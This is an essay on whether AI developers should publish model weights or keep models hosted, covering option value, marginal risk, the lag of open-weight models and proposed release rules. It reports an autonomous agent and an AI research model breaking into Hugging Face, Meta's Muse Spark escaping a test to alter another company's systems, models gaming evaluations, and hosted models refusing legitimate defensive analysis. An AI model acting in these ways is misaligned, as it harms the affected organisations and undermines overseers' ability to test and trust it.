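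Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has on the day of release, if the testers do not know how to bring them out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang proposes that developers state in advance which attackers they have in mind, including their skills, money and time. This would make it easier to see what a test left out, such as an attacker willing to wait for better tools.

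A host can repeat its tests whenever a new technique appears and restrict the model if the results are worse. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat its tests. If the model fails, the developer can warn the companies that serve it and the people whose systems are at risk, but existing copies will keep working.

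## How much is the power to recall worth?

A host that discovers a danger two years after launch can still switch its model off. That power is worth something even if the host never uses it, because nobody knows at launch whether the host will need it. Economists studying wild land and roads worked out how to value this kind of freedom in the 1970s.

### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can either preserve or build on. Building is permanent, while preserving the land this year leaves both choices open next year, when people may know more about what the land is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both papers, planners who treat the average outcome as certain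 choose the permanent action too often. Economists use the term "option value", or "quasi-option value", for the value of being able to decide later.

Hosting a model resembles preserving the land, because the developer can still publish the weights next year. Suppose a developer can publish now, or host the model for a year and then decide. In the first year, publishing is worth 2 more than hosting. After that, there is a 90% chance that the model proves safe and having it published is worth another 10, and a 10% chance that it proves dangerous and having it published does harm worth 60. These numbers are invented, and the units don't matter.

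- Publishing now is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 5 on average.
- Never publishing is worth 0.
- Hosting for a year, then publishing only if the model proves safe, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A developer that compares only "now" with "never" will publish, but it would do better to wait.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. Let X be how much better or worse things go after the first year if the weights are public, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. A developer that learns X before deciding will publish only if X is positive, so it can expect E[max(X, 0)]. A developer that learns nothing can expect only max(E[X], 0). The option value is the difference:

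E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

In the example, the option value is 9 − 3 = 6. Waiting is better as long as the loss from a year's delay is less than 6, and here it is 2. Option value is never negative, because a developer that learns something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on the developer disliking risk.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same rule to business. A firm should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of what the firm would learn by waiting. So an irreversible action can still be the right one, as Arrow and Fisher wrote. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that an analyst who has compared acting now with waiting and learning has already counted option value, so adding it separately would count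 it twice.

Later theorists have looked for exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails under some assumptions about how people trade present benefits against future ones. The 1974 result is most secure when the choice is all or nothing, and publishing a model's weights is close to that kind of choice.

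However, *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting gains nothing if the developer cannot learn anything in the meantime. Partial learning gives part of the value, so if a year of hosting would reveal a dangerous model only half of the time, the option value in the example falls from 6 to 3.

The irreversible action may also be the only way to learn anything. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where nobody can know how much there is without drilling. Supporters of open release can argue that some weaknesses are found only after outsiders have a model's weights, and Tse and colleagues count more realistic attack testing among the benefits of openness. If people learn about a model's dangers this way, the case for publishing something is stronger.

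Getting the information may not take a full release, though. Fisher and Hanemann ask how much development is needed to get it, and an exploratory well is much smaller than an oilfield. A developer could publish a smaller model from the same family, or lend the weights to outside testers under supervision. Developers also learn a good deal from hosting a model, because they see how people try to misuse it.

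### The risk that a release adds

Recalling a model prevents harm only if attackers cannot do the same damage with another one. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, which is the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and the resources they have.
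2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Establish what already defends people against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite these defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that they checked against these steps were incomplete, which doesn't mean that those studies were wrong.

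Kapoor and colleagues also found that open image generators posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images, because people could train them to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for decades, but it took more skill. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too.

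The February 2024 conclusion about software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's Mythos models, which can turn flaws into working attacks, put both assumptions in doubt. Analysts have to repeat the six steps as models and defences change.

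OpenAI's gpt-oss posed little marginal risk because it did only about as well on hands-on biology as models people could already download, according to Zhang.

Marginal risk also differs between attackers. Commey's mathematical model of release decisions, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one another way. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, copy a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers, or buy access through an intermediary. A volunteer who maintains security software often can't do any of these.

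Suppose members of each group find substitutes for the model at a constant average rate, λ, which can differ between groups. The chance that a member still has no substitute after time t is then e^(−λt). A release helps those who still have none, so if the model is equally useful to everyone, a release helps the group with the lower λ more.

In Commey's illustrative starting case, skilled attackers take just over a year on average to get a substitute for the model, and defenders take about 17 months. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one, so a release would add more to the defenders. In another of Commey's examples, attackers take five years and defenders eight months, and a release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. People who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get are a separate problem, because they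 have almost no substitutes and a release gives them nearly the model's full power.

Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured these rates. The model is still useful because it shows that a claim such as "attackers will get it anyway" may be true of an intelligence service but false of a teenager.

### A worked comparison

Option value and marginal risk can be combined in one rough comparison. Publishing is better than hosting when

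**B + wC > q · r · m · D**

- B is the value of openness apart from continuity, for example to research, privacy and competition.
- w is the chance that the host would withdraw the model for any reason, and C is what users would lose if it did.
- q is the chance that someone discovers a serious danger after release.
- r is the share of the resulting harm that a recall would prevent.
- m is the share of that harm that no other available model would cause anyway.
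- D is the total harm the danger could do.

The left side is the benefit of publishing, including continuity for users. The right side is the value of the power to recall, which is the expected harm that a recall would prevent.

With B = 10, w = 0.3 and C = 20, the left side is 10 + 6 = 16. With q = 0.02, r = 0.8 and m = 0.5, the right side is 0.008 × D. If the danger could do harm worth D = 1,000, the power to recall is worth 8 and the developer should publish. If the harm could be 10,000, it is worth 80 and the developer should keep hosting. The two sides are equal at D = 2,000.

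All of these numbers are invented to show how the answer changes when one input changes. They are not estimates for any real model.

| Change to the example | Left side | q · r · m | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.008 | 2,000 |
| Other models could cause 95% of the harm anyway (m = 0.05) | 16 | 0.0008 | 20,000 |
| The same, and B and C are also a tenth as large | 1.6 | 0.0008 | 2,000 |
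| The host notices late, and a recall prevents only a tenth of the harm (r = 0.1) | 16 | 0.001 | 16,000 |
| The host withdraws the model only if it proves dangerous (w = 0.02) | 10.4 | 0.008 | 1,300 |

The availability of other models changes the break-even point by a factor of ten. For the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension, m was probably close to zero, because Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results.

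But people who use this argument for publishing often apply it only to the risk. If a similar open model already exists, researchers and companies can use that one, so another release also benefits them less. If the benefits shrink in the same proportion as the risk, the break-even point returns to 2,000. Continuity is a partial exception, because people who rely on a particular model for their work or are attached to it may get little from a substitute.

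The final row shows what a host could gain by becoming more dependable. If customers could trust it to withdraw a model only for serious danger, publishing would have a smaller advantage and hosting would be better in more cases.

The comparison leaves out some benefits of hosting. A host's filters and account bans stop some misuse every day, whether or not it ever recalls the model. The host also keeps the option to publish later, which has value under Arrow and Fisher's argument. The comparison also leaves out a point in favour of publishing, which is the lasting harm that closed control might do.

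It also treats D as a single number, although the possible harms range from a nuisance to a catastrophe. An analyst would have to calculate the right side for each harm and add the results, and a very unlikely catastrophe could outweigh everything else in the sum. Kapoor and colleagues list a related limit of their own method, that it cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of. Finally, a total doesn't show how the benefits and harms are distributed, and the users who keep their model are mostly not the people who might suffer from its misuse.

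### When a host cannot use the power, or will not

A value of 0.8 for r is generous, because a recall prevents most of the harm only if the host notices the danger in time, has not lost the weights to a thief, and is willing to act. If these conditions are independent and have chances of 70%, 90% and 70%, all three hold only 44% of the time. Even if a recall then prevents all the harm, r falls to 0.44 and the break-even harm in the example rises from 2,000 to about 3,600.

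Whether the host notices in time depends on the kind of harm. If criminals use a model for repeated frauds, complaints from early victims can lead to a recall that protects others. If the model helps someone start an epidemic, the host may not learn of the danger until the epidemic has begun, and switching off the model will not stop the disease. The power to recall is therefore worth most against harm that repeats or builds up slowly. For a single catastrophe, it helps only if the host finds warning signs in its own tests or logs beforehand.

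A host may also see the danger but hesitate because customers would object, as they did when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Commey points out that hosting protects subscription income and keeps users dependent on the developer, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer may publish to attract users or undercut a competitor's product, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. So neither kind of developer can be relied on to choose the option the comparison supports.

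These weaknesses make the power to recall less valuable, but not worthless. Even with r at 0.1, it is worth more than everything on the left side if the possible harm exceeds 16,000.

### What it costs to keep control

While a developer waits, people go without the benefits of an open model. OECD's chapter uses climate policy to show that delay can be irreversible. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't get back, but the warming in the meantime may be just as permanent. Similarly, if a hospital can't send patients' records to an outside service and has no good model of its own, publishing an open model next year won't make up for the help it could have given doctors in treating patients this year.

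Defenders can lose time as well. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but according to Commey the models refused to process real attack commands. Hugging Face thought the models' safeguards had misclassified the material as an attack. The staff finished the analysis on their own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

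OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause of the break-in. Keeping that model's weights private had not prevented the attack. Commey warns against concluding too much from the case, because it doesn't show that publishing any model would have prevented the attack either, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work.

A developer can try to reduce the cost of delay by giving selected defenders early access and publishing the weights later. This works only if the defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the release date. Commey gives a formula for the chance of that, which is

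μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. If defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, it succeeds roughly 70% of the time. A long head start is little use to defenders who are slow to install their repairs.

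The deepest objection is that closed control may be hard to reverse too. A developer can still release a hosted model's weights later, as the argument from option value holds, but doing so may not undo the effects of having kept them closed. If a few companies host all the best models for ten years, their customers may have built everything around these services, and competitors that open weights would have made possible may never have existed. Publishing the ten-year-old weights would not create those competitors. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when most applications depend on the same few models, a single flaw can affect them all, and a few developers decide what counts as acceptable behaviour.

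Governments have noticed the danger of depending on systems that someone else can turn off. Commey reports that a US national-security memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to make sure that vendors cannot disable or substantially alter the systems their missions rely on. The Commerce Department's order that same month left Fable's customers without this protection.

Commey's model includes these losses as a one-time penalty for closed control, which covers political capture, a security breach at the provider, and failures that hit every customer at once. Commey compared permanent hosting, early access for defenders, and two kinds of open release under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent hosting came out best in 25.8% of cases in the quarter with the lowest penalties, and in 12.7% of cases in the quarter with the highest.

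Permanent hosting was best in 18.3% of all combinations, but in 7.7% with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Because these percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, they are not probabilities. They do show that an analyst who leaves out the lasting drawbacks of closed control will favour closed control too often.

In the worked comparison, these losses belong on the left side. If publishing a model would avoid lasting harm worth 24, the left side becomes 40 and the break-even harm rises to 5,000. But one release rarely makes that much difference to an industry, and a developer should count only its own contribution. It is also easier to recover from concentrated control than from published weights. Regulators can break up companies, courts can force them to share, and a competitor can publish a model of its own. These remedies are slow and may fail if the companies have become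 powerful enough to resist.

### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

The comparison so far assumes a single developer, but several developers can often build models with similar abilities, and only one of them has to publish for those abilities to become public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this leads to too many releases even when everyone means well.

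Suppose publishing would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates the value separately, and the estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer makes this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N developers publishes is 1 − F^N, where F is the chance that a single developer judges correctly. That is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

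In this model, the developer who errs most in favour of publishing decides the outcome, even though none of the developers is reckless or greedy. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and note that it is worse when nobody can undo the action.

One developer's release also changes the calculation for developers that decided against releasing. In the worked comparison, suppose D is 10,000 and a cautious developer is hosting its model because the power to recall is worth 80. A competitor then publishes a similar model, and m falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The cautious developer can still recall its own model, but that power is worth only 8. If its release would still bring most of the original benefits, the comparison now favours publishing.

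The curse is probably weaker among AI developers than in the simple model. They read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they will often make similar errors, and ten developers with the same opinion are no more likely to publish by mistake than one. But the model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, whereas developers compete with one another and some have commercial reasons to publish, which would lead to more releases than honest error alone.

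One remedy is for a developer to reason, without consulting the others, that if it is the only one that wants to publish, it has probably misjudged. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious this should make it. In their example, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, a member of a group of two should act only if its estimate of an initiative's value is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1. The members can also share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombined DNA until they could meet to discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines.

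Deferring to the group can prevent advances, many of which have come from people whose colleagues disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures, and that a fair vote might include everyone affected as well as those able to act. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that developers today are too eager to publish.

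The curse also applies when any one of several parties can stop something. A hosted model stays available only while its developer, its cloud provider and every government with power over them allow it. Each can misjudge the danger, so the chance of a mistaken withdrawal grows with the number of parties that can order one. This raises w in the comparison and makes continuity more valuable. However, these mistakes are easier to correct than a mistaken release, because a host can switch its model back on.

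A law can take the decision to publish weights away from individual developers, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws may only move the problem from developers to governments. If each government decides which weights its companies may publish, the government most optimistic about a model's safety decides for the rest.

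## How should the balance shift as models become more capable?

The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by a few months. The value of being able to recall a hosted model depends on this lag, because a recall takes an ability away from attackers only until they can download an equivalent.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared scores since January 2026 and found that open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. The margins of error are several points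 wide.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does, and longer attacks on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old hosted model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used few networks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or planning.

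US government testers at CAISI reached similar results for the same model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

| Who measured the lag, and when | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
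| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag between closed and open-weight models is much shorter than it was a few years ago. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI thinks it is for hacking, because its current range is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's current range, and the two organisations use different tests.

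These comparisons may also understate the lag, since outsiders can't test models that developers keep to themselves. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two hosted models that showed a sharp jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

Developers' own scores can give a different impression. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find flaws. A model can match the best hosted models on one skill while trailing them by half a year in hacking overall.

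### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best hosted models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

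The agencies also had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Four hosted models had done this before, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the agencies conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in.

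Moonshot later published the weights. TechInformed reports that there are 2.8 trillion of them, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so few people can run the model at home. The licence requires some companies that serve the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot some influence over the hosts that most users depend on.

The hardware barrier is also temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best hosted models within a year.

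### What a short lag changes

Suppose a host learns three months after launch that its model gives dangerous help, and switches it off. If an equivalent open-weight model appears six months after launch, the recall denies attackers that help for three months. If the equivalent takes two years to appear, the recall denies them the help for 21 months. If the host takes seven months to notice and the equivalent appears after six, the recall achieves almost nothing. In the inequality from the previous section, m is the share of harm that only this model could cause, and it falls towards zero as open-weight models catch up.

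A short lag therefore lowers the value of being able to recall any one hosted model. But the lag depends on what developers decide to publish, so a short lag doesn't by itself justify publishing their best models at once. The developer of the tenth-best open-weight model gains nothing by waiting, because people can already download better ones. The developer of the most capable one can't point to an existing equivalent, because its own release ends the lag. If a rival would publish something similar two months later, holding back keeps that capability from being downloadable for two more months.

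AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. How much they can do in a few months depends on how fast they work. Commey's formula for a head start assumes that organisations put protection in place at a constant rate, taking T months on average, so the share protected after t months is 1 − e^(−t/T).

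- If they take 6 months on average, 49% have protection after 4 months and 69% after 7.
- If they take 2 years on average, 15% have protection after 4 months and 25% after 7.

These averages are invented, but they show why three extra months can matter a lot to companies updating their software and very little to anyone who has to build a vaccine factory.

Defenders could also lose this time if only hosted developers slowed down. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 28 July in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. International participation matters because the lag could disappear if American companies paused work on their hosted models for six months while Chinese developers of open-weight models carried on.

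### The letter and the reply

Kimi K3 alarmed people in both Washington and Silicon Valley because it came close to the leading US models at a fraction of the cost. The US government considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies it accused of distillation (training a model on another model's answers). On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, and Willison counted 235 by early August. Google and OpenAI signed after initially abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

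The part of the letter that concerns safety can be set out in five steps:

1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
2. Open weights give such models to many defenders.
3. A few closed models are single points of failure. They can suffer a breach, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
4. When many people can examine a model, they find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
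5. Governments should therefore avoid premature restrictions on open models.

Amodei rejects the second and fourth steps as general rules. He thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more than defenders, and he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. His main example is biology. A capable enough model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, whereas vaccines and other defences take years to deploy even in the best case. He adds that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

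The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and accepts that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. He also rejects a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, because those who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

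His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, perhaps in secret, and use them for war and repression, a danger that has little to do with publication. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop large-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the best US models. If he is right about why the lag is so short, these measures would also lengthen it.

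The practical disagreement is about timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is a sensible rule for most products, because a government can order a recall once there is evidence of harm, but by then copies of published weights will already be in circulation. Amodei wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before release. The signatories' first four steps could all be true and still be compatible with such a test, since a test that most models pass does not amount to a prohibition.

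Both sides have money at stake. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, which depends on closed models. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Meta and Mistral publish their own. Financial interest is a weaker explanation for the positions of OpenAI and Google, since they earn far more from hosted models. A company's motives don't show whether its argument is wrong.

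### Who gains more from the same model

The best evidence for the letter's claim about defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, after hosted models refused to analyse an attack on its systems. The attacker got in through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to reconstruct these events in hours, when such work would usually take days.

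The case shows that a defender may urgently need a model that nobody else can restrict. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best hosted models but was good enough because Hugging Face needed a model it was permitted to use, not a more capable one. A somewhat older open-weight model might have worked as well.

A host could also give vetted responders a version with fewer filters. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. But a company that hasn't registered in advance may lose time during an attack, and it would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside service. Hugging Face advises defenders to check a model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

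Delangue, the company's chief executive, concluded more broadly that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

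The evidence from software supports both men. Z.AI claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, which much of the internet runs on. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But someone still has to fix each flaw, and users have to install the fix. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before every user receives the update, which can show attackers where the flaws are. GLM-5.3 used such corrections to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

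That result is evidence against assuming that equal access favours defenders, even in software, where repairs are quick. It doesn't mean attackers always win, because browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. A hosted model could probably also do the same work if its safeguards failed.

Price also matters, because low prices help both a volunteer who maintains a security library and a criminal who wants to try many targets. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

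Amodei's point about speed in biology is convincing however capable AI models are. A software company can patch millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and be given to people. It is much less certain that any current open-weight model would help an attacker enough to matter. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows how completely the model's refusals had been removed, but following such an answer takes laboratory skill, and the answer may have been wrong. Amodei himself says that tests should settle the matter.

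The letter's warning about single points of failure fits the suspension of Fable 5, which cut off every customer at once. Those customers could still use other hosted models, though, so having several suppliers is part of the remedy. An open-weight model protects against the rarer case when all suppliers refuse the same work, as Hugging Face found, or a government restricts them all together.

### What governments test now

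The US government has a voluntary safety review for leading models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and a new industry association. The Next Web also reports the exclusion, but both sources are cautious because officials have said little about the programme.

CAISI usually tests open-weight models after people can already download them. It evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025, and it completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.AI published the weights. By then the findings could inform users and defenders but no longer affect the release. The agencies tested Kimi K3 earlier, during the hosted period, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to some of their usual tests.

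In the European Union, developers of open-weight models have more explicit duties. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings additional obligations. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, advises developers of both open and closed models to put core safety measures in place before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code's drafters recognised how hard it is to monitor a published model, and therefore encourage open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. Mistral, the leading European developer of open-weight models, reportedly committed to the code.

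The threshold would have missed several of the most capable open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's V3.2, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, all roughly half the threshold or less. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but this isn't automatic. Toh and Jain warn that computing power becomes a worse guide to ability as training becomes more efficient, and they would use it only to set a minimum level of control.

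### Four rules for release

Since neither the signatories nor Amodei wants a ban, the choice is among narrower rules. Each gives users and developers something different.

| Rule | Continuity for users | Recall for developers | If other developers do not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release | Permanent copies of published models that pass | None after publication | An untested model spreads from elsewhere |
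| Tiers of access by capability | Permanent copies of less capable models only | Kept for the most capable models, which stay hosted | One published top-tier model gives everyone its abilities |
| A hosted period before publication | None at first, permanent copies later | Kept during the hosted period only | A rival's earlier release ends the head start |
| Publishing only older or weaker models | Permanent copies of models behind the best | Kept for the newest models | Users and attackers move to stronger open-weight models |

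Amodei and MacCarthy both favour a testing rule that would apply to every sufficiently capable model and exempt the smaller ones that startups and universities produce. A common objection is that anyone can strip a published model's safeguards after the test, but testers can address this by removing the safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. AISI and CAISI already switch safeguards off when they measure the abilities of US hosted models.

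Open and closed models can be given the same test but different pass marks. If a test wrongly clears a model, a company that hosts it can still switch it off, but one that has published the weights can't recall them. Wrong results may also be getting more common. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. A regulator that narrowly approves a model for hosting would therefore have good reason to refuse publication of the same model.

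Testing matters only if someone can stop a model that fails. Officials could misuse that power, as critics of the Fable 5 order feared. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks restrictions currently pose a greater risk to innovation and liberty than open models pose to security. Clear legal standards would help prevent misuse, as they would for shutdowns.

A system of tiers makes similar decisions in advance for whole classes of model. Toh and Jain propose three:

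- Models for learning have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone may download them anonymously.
- Models for exploration serve research and business. Some have open weights, while the more capable ones require registration and monitoring.
- Models at or near the frontier stay behind a hosted service for vetted organisations, and nobody may download them.

An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its abilities, autonomy, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record. The model would go in the highest tier indicated by any of these, so a developer couldn't put a dangerous model in the bottom tier by calling it educational. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers, but tie openness to how well a developer has demonstrated that a model is safe.

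Autonomy is a difficult basis for such decisions. Toh and Jain use five levels, from a model that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources and change its own deployment. The host sets the level for a hosted model, but once the weights are published, anybody can connect them to tools and let the model run for days. The body would have to judge how autonomous a model could become in other people's hands, which is much harder to measure.

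On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws. During this hosted period, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It then published the 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Two weeks is a short time to find problems in a model before publishing its weights. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared more than three weeks after the model's release. Meta made its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 publicly available on 9 July 2026 but did not disclose until 5 August that the model had reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. If Meta had published the weights two weeks after the hosted release, the public would not yet have known of the incident.

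The length of a hosted period also matters less than whether the developer is prepared to cancel the release at the end. The period has option value only if it is. Z.AI said that it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, but it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model afterwards. If the release date is fixed, the delay can still help defenders fix some flaws first, but it does little about a danger that would have justified keeping the model hosted.

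A developer that doesn't want to rely on a single date can publish the weights of a model weaker than its best. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as a hosted OpenAI model from January. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, as a hosted model only. Google similarly publishes its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini hosted. A hospital can build on the open model permanently, and the developer can still recall its best model.

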